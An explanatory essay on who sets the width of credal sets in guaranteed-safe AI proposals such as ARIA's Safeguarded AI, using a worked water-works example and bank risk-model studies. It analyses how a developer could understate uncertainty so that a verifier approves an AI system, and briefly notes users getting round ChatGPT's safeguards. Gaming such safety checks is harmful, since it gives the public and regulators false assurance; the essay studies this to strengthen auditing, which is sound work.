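# Who chooses the width of a credal set, and how the choice can be audited

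## What is the width of a credal set, and why does a safety guarantee depend on it?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with what somebody knows. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers use credal sets when the evidence does not single out one distribution. Credal sets also appear in AI safety proposals that would let an AI system run only if someone can prove that the probability of harm stays below a limit. If the proof must cover every distribution in the set, the verdict depends on the set's width, meaning the range of distributions it includes. Two developers with the same system and the same data can therefore get opposite verdicts because one chose a wider set.

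### The guaranteed-safe proposal

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that developers now check AI systems mostly by trying them out and paying people to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming"), which can miss faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. For systems that could do serious damage, Dalrymple and colleagues want the kind of quantitative assurance that society already expects of aircraft and nuclear plants.

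Their scheme has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set may have a single member, if the modellers are sure of the dynamics, or it may be a credal set. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the probability of injuring anyone stays below some limit. The verifier is an algorithm that calculates or bounds that probability for a given AI system, ideally with a proof that others can check.

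The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". Someone could prove that a controller never overdoses a reservoir with chlorine in a model where sensors never stick. The proof would be valid, but it would be useless if a real sensor stuck. Dalrymple and colleagues address the broader worry that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They answer that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. That is a fair answer, but somebody still has to state how unreliable the model is, and if they understate it, the guarantee will be too strong.

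The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme on the idea. Its founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let a system into service only if its risk stayed under a bound for every member of a family of plausible conditions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed a change of course to the speed of progress at the AI frontier. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. In it, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and redirected funding to verification tools, with cybersecurity first. The new thesis still aims at "imprecise probabilistic models", the family to which credal sets belong, and lists water and wastewater operations among its possible applications.

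### Why a set and not one distribution

Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads, and you know nothing about a second coin. If you must give a single probability of heads for each, you will probably say one half for both, even though you know much more about the first. Credal sets make this difference visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents the first coin by the single value 0.5 and the second by every value from 0 to 1. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who gave credal sets their name, held that a clear-headed person may look at the evidence and find any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary" (1985, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

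A credal set is a set of probability distributions. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (Strictly, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, in case no distribution in the set attains them.) The upper probability of harm therefore comes from the most pessimistic distribution. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses a stricter definition that also requires the set to be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. This makes no difference to a safety verdict, because mixing two distributions never makes harm more probable than it is under the worse of the two.

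Defenders of single probabilities argue that sets are unnecessary because a single distribution can also represent the difference between the two coins, through how it would respond to new evidence. One more toss would hardly change your opinion of the first coin but might change your opinion of the second a good deal. They are right that the distribution contains this information, but a safety rule that compares one number with a limit doesn't use it. Such a rule treats a probability of one in a million the same way whether it is well supported or a guess.

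Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a more direct reason to look at the upper probability. They also imagine a committee. Every member's theory fits the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can give a result below the correct estimate. Basing the decision on the highest estimate avoids this, because the true probability of harm cannot be above it. The argument assumes that the correct theory is on the committee, but in a real case whoever picks the members cannot be sure of that.

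The width of a credal set, for a given harm, is the gap between the harm's lower and upper probability. A set is often wide because there is little evidence, but it can also be wide because the evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

### A water treatment works

In an invented example, an AI system needs approval to run a water treatment works for a year. The harm is any release of unsafe water into the supply during that year. The system may not run if the upper probability of harm is above the harm limit, which is 1 in 10,000 (0.0001). Dalrymple uses the same figure in a sample specification, but his formula leaves out people who would have been harmed even if the AI had done nothing, while this example counts every release.

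The developer has a reference model, a single distribution that is its best estimate of how the works behaves under the AI's control. Under this model, the probability of a release, p0, is 1 in a million. Taken alone, p0 meets the safety requirement, since it is a hundredth of the limit.

Now the developer has to allow for the reference model being wrong. The simplest way is contamination, a device with a long record in robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate faulty assumptions, as *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) notes. The developer chooses a weight e between 0 and 1. The credal set then consists of every mixture that gives weight 1 − e to the reference model and weight e to some other distribution, which may be anything whatever. If that other distribution gives a release the probability h, the mixture gives it (1 − e) × p0 + e × h. Nothing restricts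 h, so the worst case is h = 1, where harm is certain whenever the reference model is wrong. Hence:

upper probability of harm = (1 − e) × p0 + e

*Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) credits this formula to a 1990 paper by the statisticians Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane. The best case is h = 0, which gives a lower probability of (1 − e) × p0. The worst-case probability is (1 − e) × p0 + e, so the width in this model equals the weight e. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) likewise describes e as controlling the size of the set.

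If the developer chooses e = 0.00005, a chance of 1 in 20,000 that the reference model is wrong, the upper probability of harm is 0.99995 × 0.000001 + 0.00005, or about 0.000051. This is about half the limit, so the system may run. If a more doubtful developer chooses e = 0.001, a chance of 1 in 1,000, the upper probability is about 0.001, ten times the limit, so the system may not run. The system, the data and the proof about how the system behaves under the reference model are the same in both cases. The break-even width, at which the upper probability equals the limit, is between these two values of e.

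The reference model hardly matters to either result. In the first case it contributes about 2 per cent of the upper probability, and the allowance for error, e, contributes the rest. If the engineers improved the plant until p0 was zero, the upper probability would fall only from 0.000051 to 0.00005. In the second case, lowering p0 could not make the application pass, because the upper probability is never lower than e. A developer that wants a pass therefore gains much more by reducing e than by making the plant safer.

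A value of e also means little unless the period it covers is stated. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, so a system proved safe in the model stays safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − e) to the power n. If the year at the water works counts as one step, adding the reference model's own risk gives exactly the contamination formula. If each day counts as a step, the same e of 0.00005 compounds to about 1.8 per cent over the year, about 180 times the limit. In the water-works example, e always refers to the whole year.

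Contamination is arguably too harsh, because it assumes that the water is unsafe whenever the model is wrong, and many modelling errors would be harmless. A developer who knows how the model might fail can build a smaller set and defend it. But contamination requires no such knowledge, and it reduces the choice of width to a single number that anyone can see.

### What the verifier does not check

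The verifier takes the credal set as an input. Given e = 0.00005, it correctly confirms that the upper probability of harm is about 0.000051, and given e = 0.001, it correctly confirms about 0.001. It cannot determine whether 1 in 20,000 is a reasonable allowance for error, because that depends on the conditions at this works, including its sensors and the river.

The designers of these schemes know this and use strict checks where they can. Dalrymple's programme thesis allows a powerful, untrusted AI to search for the proof because a simple, formally verified checker will reject a bad one. No such checker exists for the world model, which Dalrymple calls a "root of trust" that teams of humans must audit. Ammann similarly argues that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. So better theorem-provers would not reduce the problem of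 width, which would become a larger share of what can still go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the harm limit should ideally be set through collective deliberation about what risks a society will accept. They are vaguer about width, saying that the world model should cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. They also expect regulators to challenge a developer's assumptions. But a developer could nominally comply with all of this and still choose a small e, and the proof would still succeed.

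A credal set can be wide on one question and narrow on another, so it isn't enough to ask whether the set is large. The standard illustration is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set for one draw gives red a probability of exactly one third but allows blue any probability from zero to two thirds.

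The same can happen at the water works, and there it may be deliberate. Suppose that unsafe water gets out only if the dosing control and the alarm both fail during the year, and that each fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is 1 in a million, which is the reference model's figure. If nobody knows how the two are related, the probability of both could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000, since a single power cut might disable them together. A developer could present a set of thousands of distributions, covering every pattern of rainfall, water demand and electricity prices, and keep the two failures independent in all of them. The set would look wide, but its width on the harm, which is the width that matters, would be zero. Most ways of building a credal set allow this, though contamination does not, because it gives the same width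 to every event that is neither impossible nor certain.

### Too narrow and too wide

If a credal set is too narrow, the true distribution lies outside it, the upper probability of harm is lower than the real risk, and the system goes into service with a certificate that gives false assurance. A set that is too wide gives an upper probability so high that no system can be approved. At e = 1 the set contains every distribution, a case that *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) calls vacuous, and the upper probability of harm is 1 for every controller, good or bad. The bound stops being useful much earlier, because every controller fails once e is above the harm limit. Refusing a controller also carries a risk, since the works must then carry on with its present operators, who make mistakes too.

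Bengio and colleagues produced both errors in a simulation. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns and collected rewards, but a reward over a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent was not told which of 1,024 possible reward rules was in force. A guardrail kept a set of the rules that were still credible, took the highest probability of an explosion under any of them, and blocked the option if that probability was too high. One parameter set how credible a rule had to be to stay in the set. With a strict setting, few rules stayed in, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With a lenient setting, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent collected very little reward. Settings in between did about as well as averaging over the rules, sometimes a little better or worse.

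This was a toy experiment under favorable conditions. The true rule was always among the 1,024 candidates, and the experimenters could run 10,000 episodes and count the deaths. Nobody will run a water works 10,000 times to check whether e was right. The two errors are also unlikely to get equal attention there. If the set is too wide, the machine is stopped before its first day, and the developer who loses the contract will complain. If the set is too narrow and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, the works will most probably get through the year without a release, and the certificate will seem to have been correct.

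## Who sets the width, and at which steps?

In the contamination model, the developer set the width by choosing a single number, e, which anyone could see. Most world models have no such parameter. Their width results from a series of modelling decisions that look like ordinary engineering, and the people who make them may not realise they are setting a width.

### The choices inside a world model

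The developer of the water-works controller has to decide what can happen in the model. If the model leaves out a stuck chlorine sensor, every distribution in the credal set gives sticking a probability of zero, and widening the ranges for other failure rates can't fix this. Every model has to omit something, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model needn't be complete so long as its detail suits the safety specification. For human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and readably, they suggest listing the possibilities and having the verifier check every one. This widens the credal set, but somebody still has to write the list and decide, for example, whether it includes an operator who silences an alarm because it went off by mistake twice last week.

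The reference model is another choice. It hardly mattered under contamination, but many credal sets consist of the distributions within some distance, or radius, of the reference model, so if that model is optimistic, the set will be too.

Independence assumptions can matter more than either. Dalrymple and colleagues assume independence in their example of a self-driving car that detects objects by laser, camera and radar, though heavy snow might impair all three. The reference model for the water works assumes that the dosing control and the alarm, which each fail with probability 1 in 1,000, fail independently. Let c be the probability that the alarm fails, given that the dosing control has failed. Under independence, c is 0.001, but under complete ignorance it could be anything up to 1. The upper probability of harm reaches the limit at c = 0.1, so a developer who allows values up to 0.05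 passes and one who allows values up to 0.2 is refused. Few test records would contain enough failures of the dosing control to show which developer is right.

Some of these figures will come from experts, so the choice of experts also affects the width. Suppose three engineers put the probability of a release at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000. There are three reasonable ways to summarise their opinions, and they give different results. A credal set that keeps all three opinions has an upper probability of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. Averaging them gives about 1 in 14,000, which passes, but the file no longer shows the disagreement. Dropping the third engineer as an outlier gives an upper probability of 1 in 100,000.

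### Cutting by relative likelihood

The developer must also decide how far from the best model the set should extend. Machine-learning researchers have made this distance an explicit parameter, mostly for classifiers. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph and gives each possible label a probability, and a credal classifier gives a set of these probability distributions. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* that there is no consensus on how to construct the sets. Their method builds on *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a statistical idea from the 1960s to neural networks.

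The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. Dividing it by the likelihood of the best-fitting model gives the relative likelihood, a number between 0 and 1. A model enters the credal set if its relative likelihood is at least some plausibility threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the set, from only the best-fitting model at 1 to almost any model near 0.

Nobody can search every possible neural network, so Löhr and colleagues trained twenty and stopped each one at a different relative likelihood between the threshold and 1. They also started each network with an extreme bias towards one label, because ordinary training produces networks that cluster around the best model. Twenty networks will usually miss the most extreme members of the true set, which makes the computed set too narrow. The researchers then turned the networks' outputs into an interval for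 each label and admitted every distribution that fits inside the intervals, which makes the set too wide. Hofman and colleagues instead take one trained model and raise or lower its probabilities until the relative likelihood falls to the threshold. They shift one label at a time to keep the calculation easy, which leaves out combined shifts that might go further.

Both papers judge a method by coverage, which is how often the set contains the right distribution, and by tightness, which is higher when the intervals are shorter. They took the right distribution from data that many people had labelled, with about fifty labels for each photograph and a hundred for each pair of sentences. Lowering the threshold raised coverage but reduced tightness, and how much tightness was lost depended on the data. Löhr and colleagues got high coverage from fairly tight sets on everyday photographs, but needed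 wider sets on sentence pairs and medical scans. Hofman and colleagues could reach almost any level of coverage or tightness on the photographs and sentences, and their method also works on large pretrained models that few users could afford to retrain.

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether the width of the set could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With house-number photographs as the unfamiliar images, the score was 0.948 at a threshold of 1 and 0.582 at a threshold of 0.2. Because this test favours narrow sets while coverage favours wide ones, somebody has to say what the set is for before a benchmark can help to choose the threshold.

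### Two thousand years without a release

At the water works, suppose the developer has accumulated 2,000 comparable test years, most of them simulated, without a single release. If releases happen at a yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 years is exp(−2000r). The best-fitting rate is zero, under which a clean record is certain, so the relative likelihood of any other rate is also exp(−2000r). A threshold a therefore admits every rate up to

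r = ln(1/a) / 2000

With a threshold of 0.15, which in many problems corresponds roughly to a 95 per cent confidence interval, the set includes rates up to 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,050. That is more than nine times the harm limit, so the controller is not allowed to run. The set stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the threshold is at least exp(−0.2), or about 0.82.

The developer who needs a pass is using a threshold of about 0.82, which would reject a fair coin for coming up heads six times in ten tosses. Löhr and colleagues illustrate their method with these tosses. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and the relative likelihood of a fair coin is just under 0.818. The exact break-even threshold at the water works is slightly higher, at just under 0.819. A works whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have an 82 per cent chance of producing the same clean record.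 At a threshold of 0.15, the developer would need about 19,000 clean years to pass.

The width also depends on which test years count as "comparable". If a reviewer accepts only half of them, because the simulator never included a flood, the threshold of 0.15 admits rates up to about 1 in 530. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build this judgement into the method. They weight each past case between 0 and 1 by its similarity to the present one, and add up the weights to get the amount of relevant evidence. The radius of the credal set is ln(1/a) divided by that total, which for a clean record gives the same answer as the water-works formula. If today's conditions resemble only 200 of the 2,000 years, the upper probability rises to roughly 1 in 100. When Löhr, Hofman and colleagues degraded images of blood cells step by step, their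 credal sets grew as the classifier's accuracy fell, while those of rival methods hardly grew. But the rule that measures similarity is a modelling choice, and if it is too lenient, a dry summer will count as evidence about a flood.

They also simulated a car that could take a long safe road or a short one with a crash risk of about 27 per cent. When the data contained no crash, a cautious planner that relied on the best-fitting crash rate estimated the risk as zero and took the short road. The same planner always took the long road when it used a credal set instead of the single estimate. The water works is a harder case because a risk of 1 in 1,000, unlike one of 27 per cent, may not soon show up in the data.

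### A radius fitted to calibration data

Another approach is to state how often the set should contain the right answer and let data determine the radius. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, do this for a small model that runs on a device with little computing power. Beforehand, they run it and a much larger model on the same inputs and record the distance between the two predictions for each input. They sort these distances and use one near the high end as the radius. With 999 inputs and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, it is the 900th smallest. The small model's credal set then consists of every probability distribution within that radius of its prediction.

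The theorem behind this is attractive because it assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. The set for a new input contains the larger model's distribution with probability at least 90 per cent, provided that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new factory upstream of the water works would break that condition. The 90 per cent is also an average over inputs, so the misses could all fall in flood years. The guarantee covers only the larger model's distribution, which may itself be wrong.

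The method also needs many calibration cases when the harm is rare. If nothing is known about the cases that the set misses, a careful user has to assume the worst about them and add the miss rate to the upper probability of harm, just as the contamination formula adds e. The miss rate at the water works would then have to be below 1 in 10,000, and even for a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to give a finite radius. Each case would need a trustworthy distribution to compare against.

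A radius also has no meaning until someone specifies the distance. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts data generated by another, and which changes if the two swap roles. For example, suppose the set is centred on the original reference model, which puts a release at 1 in a million, and has the radius of 0.00095 that came from the 2,000 test years. If the divergence measures how poorly the candidates predict the reference model's data, as in Löhr and colleagues' 2026 method, the set includes probabilities up to about 1 in 1,050. If it measures how poorly the reference model predicts the candidates' data, as in Huang and colleagues' method, the limit is about 1 in 4,600. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) measure the width of a whole set as half the largest distance between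 any two members, and they leave the choice of distance to the practitioner.

### Is there a right width?

With all of these methods, someone still has to choose a threshold, a miss rate or a distance. Who should choose, and whether they can choose wrongly, depends on what the width is supposed to represent.

One answer is that the width reflects a person's actual dispositions. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley treats lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £1 million if the works releases unsafe water. An engineer who would pay no more than £1 for the ticket, and would not sell one for less than £1,000, has a lower probability of 1 in a million and an upper probability of 1 in 1,000. Walley's rules forbid prices that would let an opponent guarantee the engineer a loss, but they allow a narrow gap between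 the two prices, so a developer who sets e at 0.00005 can satisfy all of them.

If this is what width means, the developer is the only authority on it, and an auditor can check only whether the report is sincere. That may be fine for a private bet, but it seems beside the point for a licence, since the people who drink the water have no reason to accept the developer's prices. They could ask for someone else's, but nothing in the theory determines whose. Huang and colleagues mention several reasons to use a set of probabilities. A person's beliefs may not be uniquely defined (they may expect rain in London on two or three days a week), a probability may change over time, or someone may be able to estimate a fixed probability only within a range. In the last two cases, the set can be right or wrong about something outside the person's head.

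That suggests a second answer, that the right width is whatever the evidence warrants. Domain experts would then choose the width and have to explain their reasons to everyone else. Relative likelihood fits this view well, because the data determine how well each hypothesis does against the others, but they do not determine where to set the threshold. Hofman and colleagues prove that the sets are nested, so the set for a lower threshold contains the set for any higher one. The evidence therefore supplies a family of credal sets and leaves the choice among them open. It also provides no assessment of hypotheses that nobody wrote down. Still, experts can say with some confidence that certain widths are indefensible. Few would accept a threshold that rejects a fair coin after six heads in ten tosses, even if they could not agree on whether to use 0.05 or 0.15.

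Coverage could settle that disagreement. On this view the right width is the one that achieves a stated success rate, so a regulator or the public can choose the rate and a statistician can work out the width. The match between a threshold of 0.15 and 95 per cent confidence comes from Wilks' theorem, which Löhr and colleagues invoke in their 2026 paper. But the theorem's conditions don't hold at the water works, because the best-fitting rate is zero, the lowest possible value. Calculated directly, a works with a true rate just above 1 in 1,050 would still have a 15 per cent chance of going 2,000 years without a release, so the threshold of 0.15 gives 85 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent, the threshold would have to be 0.05, and the set would admit rates up to about 1 in 670. The developer's threshold of 0.82 gives 18 per cent confidence.

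A stated coverage rate is not sufficient either. A method could achieve 95 per cent coverage by returning every possible distribution 95 per cent of the time and a tiny set that misses the true one the rest of the time. Somebody also has to check the rate against outcomes, and when the harms are rare, statistical tests may not detect that it is wrong.

A width may also partly express caution. Economists have worried about this because of a model in which people judge each option by its worst expected result over a set of distributions. Someone who acts boldly in that model might have a small set because they know a lot or because they don't much mind being wrong, and their behaviour doesn't reveal which. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) separated knowledge from caution with a model in which a person puts weights on the candidate distributions, and a separate curve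 describes how much the person dislikes not knowing which is correct. Thibault Gajdos and colleagues (2008) start from the set that the available information supplies, and let a less cautious person shrink it towards its centre before looking at the worst case. Löhr and colleagues' 2026 method similarly separates two kinds of caution. The plausibility threshold determines which distributions enter the set, and another parameter determines how heavily the worst outcomes count in the decision.

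The guaranteed-safe proposal doesn't separate ignorance from caution. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution where feasible, and the verdict then depends on comparing the worst case with a harm limit that already reflects how much risk society will accept. If the experts report an upper probability of 1 in 1,000, a regulator cannot tell how much of it reflects ignorance and how much reflects caution. It would be cleaner if the experts left their caution out and the public put its own into the harm limit. The separation can't be complete, though, because choosing between 0.05 and 0.15 is partly a decision about how unlikely a danger must be before people may ignore it. Experts have no special authority over that decision, which is one argument for letting a regulator fix a minimum width.

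The evidence view and the caution view fit together reasonably well. Experts would decide which hypotheses to consider and how well each fits the data, and those who bear the risk, or a regulator acting for them, would decide where to set the cutoff. The developer would supply data and arguments but would not have the final say on either decision. Only the betting-price view gives the developer the final say.

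### Expert audit and public deliberation in the proposals

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. We can infer a good deal from this ranking about who could examine the width.

| Level | World model | What happens to the width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nobody can examine it |
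| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | It is buried in the simulator |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested on whether they give enough credence to models that humans have made | The test can expose a set that leaves out published science |
| 3 | Causal models that human domain experts have fully audited | Experts can question each assumption |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Physics settles much of it, but not the starting conditions |
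| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | There is nothing to choose |

One system can mix the levels, with strict models for its sensors and looser ones for the people around it. But a level describes how people built and checked a model, not how wide the model is. Auditors at level 3 could approve every equation at the water works and still accept the assumption that the alarm and the dosing control fail independently.

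Dalrymple's programme thesis for ARIA gives experts and the public different roles. In its workflow diagram, the safety specification comes from collective deliberation, and the mathematical model comes from trusted expert groups, scientific papers and data. AI assistants draft changes to both, and humans review every change. The width is part of the model, so the experts and their AI assistants set it. The public takes part through a "sociotechnical gate", where diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and make the final decision on deploying a system. The gate is supposed to assure that benefits exceed risks "in expectation". A credal set has no single expectation, so a system might pass under some of its distributions and fail under others. The stakeholders would then need to know the width, and who chose it, before deciding.

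ARIA (2024) made the same division in its call for proposals for this part of the work. Domain experts would develop the world models, and stakeholders would deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. ARIA later funded six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, to develop deliberation procedures and legal frameworks.

In the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA has cancelled the programme's machine-learning area, whose £18 million went to the verification tools. The original thesis had put the sociotechnical gate in that area, but the work on deliberation survived because ARIA had already moved it elsewhere. Ammann still wants diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and hopes for specifications close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection. But the description of this work no longer includes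 the decision on whether a system goes into service. It now includes the questions of how a regulator could rely on a vendor's proof and which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge.

The new thesis gives more detail than the old one about how an audit might work. Ammann wants tools that show human reviewers the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions on which a guarantee rests, and that record where choices came from. Such tools could help a reviewer notice that c never exceeds 5 per cent, or that nobody modelled a stuck sensor. It may be some time before anyone tries them on a credal set, because the programme is starting with cybersecurity, where much of the world model is computer code and less of it is guesswork than in a model of a river. Ammann places imprecise probabilistic models at the far end of the range of systems the programme hopes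 to reach, and the programme's funding runs only to the end of 2027.

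## Why would a developer understate its ignorance, and do firms do this?

Reviewers need such tools mainly because developers may understate their ignorance. A developer at the water works who believes that e should be 0.001 loses the contract by reporting that value and wins it by reporting 0.00005. Whether understating e is worthwhile depends on the chance of being caught and the consequences.

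### When understating pays

Let B be the value of approval to the developer, L the loss it suffers if someone catches the understatement, and q the chance that someone does. A developer who honestly reports a wide set gets nothing. One who understates the width gets B and loses qL on average, so understating pays when

B > qL

The rule leaves out conscience and assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) traces this kind of trade-off to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment.

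Suppose that only an accident would expose the understatement, and that the true rate of releases is at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If the developer looks five years ahead, q is at most 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.005, so L must exceed about 200B to deter it. If approval is worth £10 million, L must exceed about £2 billion. A firm with assets of £100 million can't lose more than that, however large the fine, so understating would cost it at most about £500,000 on average.

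Even this probably overstates the deterrent. The developer may well believe its reference model, which puts the rate at 1 in a million, and may only be hiding how unsure it is. If the model is right, q is about 5 in a million and L must exceed 200,000B. A firm that hides a real danger runs the risk that an accident will expose it. But if a firm hides its ignorance and the plant turns out to be safe, no accident will reveal that the firm had no grounds for calling it safe.

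*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) describes a similar difficulty in banking. Regulators let a bank borrow more if its risk model makes extreme losses look unlikely. Only an extreme loss can show that the model was too optimistic, and by then the heavily indebted bank has defaulted and cannot pay a penalty. Colliard also finds that banks will choose optimistic models if the rules respond too strongly to banks' reports relative to the cost of misreporting. A harm limit is an extreme case, because a tiny change in e near the break-even width reverses the verdict.

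Bank regulators can penalize poor risk models, but the penalties may be too small. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, compared a theory of the best penalties with data from 19 banks and concluded that existing penalties gave banks little reason to improve their models and encouraged them to underreport risk.

A better chance of detection deters understatement much more than a bigger fine does. If an auditor had a one in ten chance of catching the understatement after approval, L would only need to exceed 10B.

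### Banks that estimate their own risk

No regulator yet licenses AI systems on the basis of credal sets, so there are no applications to examine. The closest evidence comes from banks. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is its owners' money, so that the owners bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually find capital expensive, so they would rather hold less of it. Since 2007, the international agreement Basel II has let them use their own risk models to calculate how much they need, subject to a supervisor's approval. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital it must hold.

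Germany introduced this system in stages, which let Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, make a comparison close to an experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each, and had up to five years to finish. They also reported default probabilities for the portfolios that had not yet moved, where the estimates had no effect on capital. A firm could therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of default in the same year, while the estimate affected capital at only one of them.

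For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. They were also less accurate. In every year from 2008 to 2012, loans under the new system defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, while the predictions for portfolios not yet under it were about right or slightly too high. Supervisors had approved the better-performing models first, so one would have expected the opposite. Behn and colleagues calculate that if capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent more, against the unsecured part of these loans.

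The gaps were largest where underestimating saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, cutting a low default probability saves more capital than an equal cut to a high one. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default and 0.53 per cent did, almost nine times as many. Among the quarter with the highest estimates, the ratio was 1.2. Sorting loans by the banks' own estimates exaggerates this pattern, because the lowest estimates would include many accidental underestimates even if every bank were honest. But sorting cannot explain why banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year.

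Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate for an existing loan when it moved to the new system. A systematic drop would have attracted the supervisors' attention. But the banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Some of the information in a credit model is a matter of judgement, such as the quality of a firm's management, and banks may have stopped recording such information when it was unfavourable. An auditor who checked only whether estimates for existing loans fell when they moved to the new system would have missed the underestimation on new loans.

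### Trading losses and model choices

Large banks also measure the risk of their own trading. They report a value-at-risk, usually the loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and a higher value-at-risk means they need more capital. A day on which a bank loses more than its value-at-risk is a violation, and some banks publish how many they have each quarter. Begley and colleagues collected these counts for 16 banks between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should average about 0.63 violations a quarter. The actual average was close to this over the whole period, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007–2009.

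Banks had more violations after they lost equity, the book value of their owners' stake. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more violations the next quarter, more than twice the average number. A bank that gambles more after a loss should report a higher value-at-risk, so gambling alone wouldn't produce extra violations. The researchers compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank whose equity had fallen this far understated its risk by about 20 per cent.

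Perhaps some banks had models that broke down in the crisis, just as they were losing equity. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five violations in a year faces extra scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge, so a bank below the threshold has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank already above it has less to lose from one more violation. Model quality should not change abruptly at the threshold. Banks on course to stay below it averaged 0.28 violations in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks on course to land between it and the next threshold, at ten. But a model that has failed several times recently may keep failing for a while, and with only 24 of the 445 observations in the second group, it is hard to tell a jump at the threshold from a steep rise around it.

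These results don't show which parts of their models the banks adjusted. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to identify their methods. Some banks simulated a wide range of random market movements, while others only replayed past ones. On the most cautious estimate, random simulation raised reported risk by 10 per cent. Reported risk was 50 per cent higher at banks that used more than the required one year of past data, though these banks may have differed from the others in other ways too. Banks with little equity were about 30 per cent less likely to choose the conservative methods. The less conservative methods seldom led to enough violations for a penalty. In the 2026 version of the paper, Merrouche and colleagues add that banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower risk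 but had higher actual market risk.

Of the bank studies, this one comes closest to the water works, because deciding how many years of market data to use is much like deciding which test years count as "comparable", and a bank could defend either choice to a supervisor. Some larger changes to a model did need the supervisor's approval. For those changes, banks with little equity were no more likely than others to move to a looser model, but they were less likely to move to a stricter one.

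### Did they know?

A low risk estimate can be honest. Suppose several banks assess the same firm in good faith and their estimates scatter around the true value. The most optimistic bank may offer the best terms and win the loan, so only its estimate enters the records. The recorded estimates will then be too low on average, even though no bank deliberately lowered its own.

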